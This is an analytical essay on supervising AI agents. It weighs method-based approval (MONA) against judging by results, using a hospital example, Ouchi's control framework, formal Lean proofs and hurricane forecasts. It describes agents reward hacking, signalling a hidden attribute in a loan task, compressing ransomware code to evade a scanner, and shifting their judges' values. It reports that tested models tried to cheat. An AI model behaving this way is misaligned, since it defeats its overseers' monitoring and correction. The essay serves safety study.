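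The AI seems to have had an advantage because it could say more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the returning debaters.

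The more troubling result for an overseer is that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. The share of a speaker's claims that were false also had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but few hospitals could wait that long before approving a plan.

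Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade members of the public in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. A director who has a week and staff to check the facts should do better. She could also limit how much the agent may write to support a proposal, though in this study such a limit only made the AI about as persuasive as expert debaters. Farquhar and colleagues let an agent under MONA explain why its action is a good idea, but they warn that this can make cheating within a single step more likely.

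### Why both results can be right

Farquhar and colleagues kept the feedback the same and changed whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions, while Liang and colleagues changed what the customer in the shop knew when giving the verdict. The customer judged each conversation as a whole, so the assistant had no later reward to prepare for. A false claim about a television is a single-step cheat, which MONA doesn't address.

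The hospital could have both problems. Suppose the agent proposes moving frail patients to a side ward and writes that a nurse will be there all night, but there is no night nurse. If the director judges the proposal in advance without checking the rota, the agent earns approval for a false statement. If she judges it a week later, she will have heard about the patients who fell. In contrast, she sees no reason in advance to move the registration desk, but if she judges the move by the waiting times a month later, it looks like one of the agent's best ideas.

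Hindsight works only if the harm has become visible by the time of the judgement. In the earlier equation, V = R + U, it helps with the parts of U that have shown up by then and that the judge connects with the action. Liang and colleagues' simulated customers saw whether a product met their requirement, which was most of what mattered to them. An assistant trained this way would not be penalised for lying about a feature that the simulation never checked.

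Farquhar and colleagues argue that RLHS addresses one single-step problem, chatbots that tell people what they want to hear, but that hindsight can bring multi-step cheating back. For future systems more capable than people, they think it would be safer to use advance approval and to address single-step cheating in other ways, such as giving overseers better tools.

A further experiment on the loan task supports this. Approval depended on how well a frozen copy of the model finished the task, rather than on a forecast. The copy never learned anything, so the agent couldn't train it to cooperate. But the agent soon learned the same way of signalling nationality through its tone, and the copy acted on the signal.

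This shows that cutting off later rewards does little good if the approval is based on them, but not that judging after the results always fails. Using nationality raised the score in the loan task, so anyone who judged by that score would have favoured using it. The shop's measure of a good purchase didn't have this flaw.

Farquhar and colleagues would expect some kinds of hindsight to be safer than others. If the director finished the task herself in a realistic simulation, the agent would gain nothing from setting up a cheat that she would almost never complete, but it could still gain by nudging her into completing one without realising it. If the agent finished the task in the simulation, the incentives would be much like those of ordinary training, except that the agent couldn't learn to exploit anything the simulation left out. If the overseer waited for the real results and used them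 to reward each action, she would be doing ordinary reinforcement learning by hand.

### When the later judge has changed

Judging in hindsight also rewards an agent for changing the person who will judge it, a weakness researchers were discussing by 2022. In their example, an AI system considers showing people an advertisement that would leave them obsessed with paperclips. Someone who judges the plan in advance sees where it leads and rejects it. The people who have seen the advertisement are delighted with the results, so they rate the plan as excellent.

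A more realistic version could happen in the hospital if the agent gradually changed staff training until nurses saw patients on trolleys in the corridor as normal. The director would refuse this today, but if she asked the nurses in two years, they might say the department was running well.

RLHS doesn't protect against an agent that changes what the judge cares about, because it corrects only her beliefs about what happened. The shop experiments couldn't have revealed this problem, since each customer's requirement stayed the same throughout.

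People's later opinions can also be better than their earlier ones. Nurses who dislike a new roster in advance may find after three months that they sleep better. If the director always relied on the opinions people held before a change, she would miss what they learn by living with it. But it is hard to tell this learning from manipulation, because people end up pleased in both cases.

It may be possible to combine the two approaches. The hospital could train a program on past results to predict what each proposal would lead to. Before the agent acted, the director would look at the predictions and decide, by her present standards, which outcome she preferred. She wouldn't have to work out the consequences unaided, and the agent couldn't earn a better rating by changing her standards later.

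This arrangement can unintentionally turn back into judging after the results. If a predicted future is too unfamiliar for the director to assess, she may check only whether the people in it seem happy, which leaves the judging to them. The same thing happens if the program predicts only what staff will write in their reports. She would learn more from predictions of plain facts, such as how many patients will fall at night or wait on trolleys.

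One suggestion for plans that run over many years is to judge them in short stages. Today's director decides whether next year looks acceptable, including whether next year's director will still be fit to judge. That director then does the same for the year after. Each director has to assess a future that is only slightly unfamiliar. But a change as gradual as the one in the nurses' training could pass every stage.

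The choice of what to predict also matters for MONA. Farquhar and colleagues rule out approval that depends on the results of the agent's action, but any useful forecast draws on past results, as the director's experience does. If the program has learned to predict the four-hour figure, it will recommend moving the registration desk. To avoid this, it would have to predict what happens to the patients, which the hospital may never have recorded.

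## When the argument holds and when it fails

Nobody can judge an agent by its results at a hospital that has never recorded what happens to its patients, and a medical director who can't follow the agent's plan can't judge it by its method either. Managers faced both problems long before AI agents existed, and Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, sorted jobs by which kind of judgement a manager can make.

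### Watching the work or measuring the result

Ouchi starts from the idea that an organisation can measure only what its employees do and the results they produce. Whether either measurement is useful depends on the job.

| | Manager understands how the work produces the result | Manager doesn't understand this |
|---|---|---|
| Can measure the result | Apollo moon programme | Fashion boutique |
| Can't measure the result | Tin-can plant | Research laboratory |

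In a tin-can plant, a manager who sees the workers and machines follow the right steps knows that proper cans are coming out, even without looking at them. Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique can judge each buyer's results by how far it had to mark down their leftover stock. The Apollo programme could have checked either the steps or the result, since engineers could specify every step and everyone would know whether the capsule came back. A manager with this choice would normally take the cheaper approach, but Ouchi says a single failure would have been so serious that Apollo had hundreds of ground controllers monitoring every step.

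The Apollo example supports premise 4 even without premise 3. The engineers had a complete specification and understood the process, but it still made sense to check the method, because by the time anyone could measure a bad result, it would have been too late.

AI systems fall into all four groups. A coding agent that writes short, readable programs for a task with thorough tests is like Apollo, because people can check both the code and what it does. Ought's review of research on iron supplements is closer to the tin-can plant, because people can check each step but might wait years to learn whether the advice helped. Mathematical proofs and hurricane forecasts are like the boutique, because people can check the result without knowing how the system produced it. An agent that runs an emergency department or plans a research programme lasting decades is like the laboratory, because people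 would struggle to judge either its methods or its results.

The laboratory in Ouchi's example can't reward results, because it may take fifty years to learn what a discovery is worth, and it can't write rules that lead to discoveries. Companies in this position rely on what he calls "clan" control. They hire people whose long training has given them the right values, and they reinforce those values through customs such as seminars and publishing in journals. Ouchi says general hospitals also depend on the values doctors and nurses learn in training, because so much of the work is ambiguous and done in teams that no audit could establish what each person contributed. Bevan and Hood took a similar view of the English targets, describing staff conscience as patients' main protection.

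The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is training that tries to give it a good character. But an agent can behave well under supervision for several reasons, and the director can't tell from its record which one applies. Ouchi thinks people who work together must be able either to trust each other or to monitor each other closely. The director can do neither with an agent in the fourth group. The safety argument doesn't help her much here, because premise 2 fails and she has no methods to approve. This doesn't justify rewarding results instead. She can leave the work to people, or separate out pieces that belong in another group, such as forecasting tomorrow's arrivals.

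Supervising methods also takes more staff. Ouchi studied a company's parts division where 22 employees bought about 100,000 different items a year from 3,000 manufacturers. They compared bids and mostly didn't need to know how anyone made the parts. The warehouse, where foremen watched people work, had about 1,400 employees, including 150 managers. Most of the others moved boxes, so the comparison is loose, but approving methods does take up the director's time. Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control*, studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and found that supervising methods and measuring results are not substitutes. The hospital could reward approved methods and still watch the four-hour figure for signs of trouble.

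### A break-even rule

Premise 4 says that the harm avoided by a restriction exceeds the benefit given up. To test this for a whole class of strategies, the director needs five quantities:

- p is the chance that a strategy found without the restriction does harm nobody foresaw.
- d is the chance that someone catches this harm and undoes it.
- L is the loss if nobody does.
- m is the expected harm of the methods she would approve instead.
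- g is the benefit forgone, meaning the extra good the unrestricted strategy would do apart from any such harm.

Without the restriction, the expected harm is p(1 − d)L. With it, the expected harm is m. So she should restrict the agent when

p(1 − d)L − m > g.

Suppose p is 2 per cent, L is 1,000, m is 3 and g is 10. The table shows how the answer changes as some of these figures vary.

| Assumption | Harm avoided | Benefit forgone | Better choice |
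|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody catches the harm (d = 0) | 17 | 10 | Restrict |
| Staff catch and undo 60 per cent of it (d = 0.6) | 5 | 10 | Don't restrict |
| d = 0.6, but L is 10,000 | 77 | 10 | Restrict |
| d = 0, but m is 12 | 8 | 10 | Don't restrict |

With the original loss of 1,000, the two choices are equal when d is 0.35. With a loss of 10,000, lifting the restriction makes sense only if staff catch and undo more than 93 per cent of the harm. The last row shows the case where familiar methods are worse than people think, as in the medical reversals.

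Staff can't always undo a harm they notice. If they notice 80 per cent of harmful strategies and can reverse three-quarters of those, d is 0.6. Everyone eventually noticed what had happened at the English eye clinic, but nobody could restore the patients' sight, so d was zero.

The argument is strongest when a mistake would do great harm and be hard to reverse, the approved methods have a good record on the harms that matter, and the agent's own ideas would add little. It is weakest when staff can easily correct mistakes or when the usual methods already do a lot of damage.

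The rule is based on averages, so a hospital that couldn't survive a loss of 1,000 might reasonably restrict the agent even when the rule favours taking the risk.

### Numbers that nobody has

The director can estimate m from the hospital's records, though only for harms that somebody recorded. She can estimate part of g by comparing scores, but only if she lets an unrestricted agent run somewhere. People who have thought hard about g disagree widely about it. Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* that restricting future systems might prevent practically everything they could have achieved.

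Nobody can yet give a good figure for p or d in open-ended work. Suppose reviewers find six harmful strategies among 500. Then p is 1.2 per cent if they found them all, and 12 per cent if they found one in ten. To learn which, the director could plant 20 harmful strategies among the ordinary ones and count how many the reviewers spot. If they spot 16, they are good at finding the kinds of harm she thought to plant, but premise 3 is about harms she wouldn't think of.

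L is also hard to estimate, because the worst losses are rare or have never happened, and a small error in their probability can change the answer.

She can get further by turning the rule round and asking how large p would have to be for the restriction to be worthwhile:

p > (g + m) / ((1 − d)L).

With d at 0.6 and L at 1,000, that is 3.25 per cent. For a strategy that could do 100,000 units of irreversible harm, it is 0.013 per cent, or about one in 7,700. The director doesn't know p in either case. She might feel able to say that fewer than one in 30 new ways of ordering blood tests would do serious unforeseen harm, but have no basis for saying that fewer than one in 7,700 new discharge policies would.

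### Proofs that a computer can check

The case for letting an agent use any method is clearest in mathematics. A formal proof is one that has been checked down to the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a computer generally does the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is a widely used language and program for this.

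Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long. Xena, a blog about Lean, reports that an ordinary machine couldn't check it, so the check required a borrowed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. No overseer could judge a proof like that by reading it, but she doesn't have to. The statement of the theorem fits in two lines, and if those lines are right and Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is true.

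Getting the two lines right takes some care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version that appears to state the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. That version is false, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do little damage, since Lean would never accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy would be worse, because an agent could prove the easy version and appear to have succeeded.

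In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 of the 290 cases where a theorem came with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count three proofs that OpenAI withdrew within days and 14 others that needed repairs. They consider this normal for mathematics at this level. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code.

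Some statements are much harder to read than Fermat's. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. Another company, Axiom, has published a formal proof of it, but understanding the theorem's statement in Lean requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that fit no general pattern. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

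Mathematicians value more than a correct statement. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof published with it. The mismatch should matter to readers who hope to learn from the written argument, though not to those who only want to know whether the theorem is true. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen complains that the paper introduces its key idea deep in the text as if it were obvious, and that the accompanying Lean proof doesn't help anyone understand it.

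So U isn't quite zero even here, but people can add the missing understanding later, and nobody is harmed in the meantime. OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how waves focus, and a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. It described the manuscripts as raw research data and, according to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. In the rule, L is small and g is very large. Rewarding only arguments that mathematicians could have endorsed in advance might have ruled out some of these results.

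A true theorem can be dangerous, for example if it gives a fast way to break a widely used encryption scheme. Restricting the agent to familiar proof techniques wouldn't prevent that, because the harm would come from the result, not from how the agent reached it.

### Forecasts that the weather checks

Nobody can follow Google DeepMind's hurricane model step by step from its data to its forecast. Forecasters rely on it because they can see within days how far off it was for each storm. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, a gain that would normally take about a decade. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the model's five-day predictions of storms' paths were up to 30 per cent better than the official US ones through early September.

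This was the second good season for DeepMind's model. According to *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes*, from The Weather Network, it beat the official forecast in the eastern Pacific in 2025 at every range from two to five days. When Hurricane Isaias formed in autumn 2026, conventional models first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana. According to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, DeepMind's model predicted from the start that the storm would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

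The same checks can expose a bad model. An AI model from Europe's main forecasting centre looked very promising in 2025, but its predictions of how strong storms would become turned out to be worse than a simple historical average. Fixing the problem took longer than catching it. In August 2026 the developers added a correction that cut the error to about a third in tests on the previous year's storms. It didn't yet cover the sets of multiple forecasts that professionals prefer, so Local 10 advised caution about those for the rest of the season.

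Even a score that measures a forecast's distance from the hurricane's true path is an incomplete specification, because it doesn't penalise forecasts that keep changing. Officials deciding whether to evacuate an island can't easily use a forecast that swings back and forth every six hours, so the US National Hurricane Center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. DeepMind's model had the smallest average error for Hurricane Lowell's path near Hawaii, but its early forecasts jumped around far more than the official ones. Human forecasters deal with this by treating the model's output as advice and adjusting it before they publish.

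Two other features of forecasting make the opacity easier to accept. A forecast doesn't affect the storm, so the model can't improve its score by changing the outcome. Each storm also provides many forecasts that can be checked against results, so a track record builds up fast. That record will still contain few examples of the rarest and strongest hurricanes, where an error would matter most.

An agent running an emergency department has none of these advantages. Its actions, such as registering patients late, change both what happens to patients and what the computer records about them. When it sends a patient home, nobody sees how she would have done if admitted. The harm may take years to appear, and by then the hospital may have changed its staff, building and agent. An agent that manages a company's suppliers or decides who receives a benefit is in much the same position. The safety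 argument is most useful in cases like these, as long as the director can find parts of the work she can judge.

### Trying a strategy on a small scale

Someone who thinks the restriction gives up too much may prefer to test unfamiliar strategies before relying on them. They can use a sandbox, an isolated copy or simulation where mistakes can't do any real damage. Xena describes running Anthropic's 13 million lines of code in one, because AI-written code could in theory delete every file on the computer. They can also release a strategy in stages. The hospital, for example, could try it on one ward, then three, then everywhere.

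Staged release makes the first loss smaller. Suppose again that 2 per cent of strategies are harmful and that a harmful one costs 1,000 if the hospital adopts it everywhere. A trial on one ward limits the damage to 50 and reveals 70 per cent of the harmful strategies. The expected harm is then

0.02 × (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 1,000) = 6.7.

Subtracting 3 for the harm of the usual methods leaves 3.7, well below the benefit of 10. On these figures, trials are better than the restriction, even though nobody predicts what a strategy will do.

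The answer depends mostly on the 70 per cent. A one-month trial wouldn't have revealed the deaths that followed beating-heart surgery, since the early results looked better. A trial in one hospital wouldn't show forty hospitals competing for the same agency nurses. Sandboxes have a similar weakness because they simulate only the side effects their builders knew about. An agent that can tell a trial from ordinary work might also behave differently in each.

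When the possible loss is very large, the number of trials needed becomes a problem. If there is no chance of catching the harm and the other figures stay the same, the restriction is worthwhile unless p is below 1.3 per cent. By the 3/N rule of thumb, the hospital would need 231 clean trials to be fairly sure that p is that low. If the loss were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, it would need about 231,000 trials.

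Trials and the restriction can also work together. The director may not know what forty small changes will do, but she can judge whether it is safe to try them on one ward for two weeks with a nurse watching for problems. The method she approves is then the trial. If enough trials go well, the plan builds a track record and becomes a familiar method, as a new drug does.

This works as long as the trials inform the director and don't train the agent. If the hospital uses the result of every trial as a reward, training will favour whatever looks good on a small ward for two weeks, and the director will be rewarding outcomes again.

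### Overseers can learn

Some strategies may be hard to judge only because nobody has explained them yet, and these may be easy to judge in a few years. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted unfamiliar chess concepts from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. They showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts, and the grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kind. The evidence is limited, because all four were among the best players in the world and chess gives clear feedback.

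Mathematicians are learning in a similar way. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled a well-known problem about distances between points. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Tools for checking are also improving. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor describe how language models can translate a mathematics paper into Lean in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*. Early in 2026 they had to build their own procedures for this, but by November a basic set of prompts was enough for papers of up to 150 pages that rely only on Lean's standard library. They say people still have to learn to read the resulting statements, because Lean checks only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions.

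A machine can take over only some of that reading. Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving every ambiguity in ordinary mathematical writing is, in general, even harder than telling whether an arbitrary program will stop, which no algorithm can do. People can still check a particular statement carefully, but no tool can guarantee a faithful translation every time, and a hospital's aims are much vaguer than a mathematician's.

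When overseers can judge more of an agent's good ideas in advance, restricting the agent gives up less, but when they can also catch and undo more mistakes afterwards, the restriction prevents less harm. Suppose the director learns to judge many of the agent's good ideas in advance, so that the restriction gives up 6 instead of 10. With d at 0.5, the harm avoided is 7, so the restriction is now worthwhile, though it wasn't before. If the same learning also helps her staff catch and undo more mistakes, and d rises to 0.7, the harm avoided falls to 3 and the restriction is no longer worthwhile.

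The agent is improving too. Learning a new concept took the grandmasters some study, and writing a companion paper takes experts away from other work. If an agent produces new strategies faster than people can absorb them, the share that the director can judge will shrink even as she gets better at her job. She could slow the agent to her own pace or reward it for explaining its ideas, but rewarding explanations is risky if she also decides whether they are good.

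### Whether to use MONA now

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was "probably unnecessary" for the time being and recommended more monitoring first, since developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They expected that to change, especially if models seemed able to copy themselves.

They illustrate the change with an agent that makes money by operating a computer. It discovers that it can earn more by sending people emails that lock their files and demand a ransom. The developers never imagined this, but their scanner for outgoing code catches it. The developers then make the scanner's verdicts part of the reward, and ordinary training teaches the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. An agent under MONA would have no reason to learn this, because the overseer wouldn't see compressing the code as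 useful, whether or not she had ever thought about scanners.

Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. A lack of detected problems after such training could be misleading. If p is 2 per cent and d is 0.6, then 1.2 per cent of strategies do harm that staff catch and undo, and 0.8 per cent do harm that they miss. Training against the monitor removes the 1.2 per cent. If half of those strategies become honest work and half become disguised harm, the monitor detects no problems, but the uncaught share rises to 1.4 per cent. Under the break-even rule, the harm avoided by restricting the agent then rises from 5 to 11, which outweighs the benefit of 10.

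For this reason, they thought a developer might need MONA even in early 2025 if it cared greatly about some safety property, couldn't accept even a low rate of disguised failures, and didn't trust its monitor to catch them all. They also advised against ordinary long-horizon training for any system whose reward includes a monitor, unless its developers can tolerate hidden reasoning.

The general advice rested partly on the view that agents were still too weak to need the method, which is now out of date. By late 2026 AI systems were solving mathematical problems that had been open for decades, so they are no longer weak in general. Shah also said in early 2025 that there was little serious reward hacking. Eighteen months later, AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time.

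A more capable agent can do more harm, but it also has better ideas to give up, so greater ability alone doesn't determine whether the argument holds. When Byrnes wrote his critique, he thought that supervising an AI system's process might not hurt its work and might even improve it, because the systems of the day were poor at figuring things out for themselves. He expected supervision to hold systems back severely once they became good at this, and today's systems are much closer to that point.

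The answer depends heavily on d, the chance of catching a harm and undoing it. AISI can still often detect cheating, and developers have made recognisable cheating rare in some models, so the advice to monitor first still looks right for much ordinary work. If an agent writes software with good tests, or drafts rosters that a nurse will read before anyone works them, staff can correct most of its mistakes. Monitoring first looks much less safe as a general rule. An agent that decides which patients go home, at a hospital that doesn't follow them up, already meets the conditions for the exception. The hospital's director would do better to reward only methods she can judge, or to start following patients up before she lets the agent decide.
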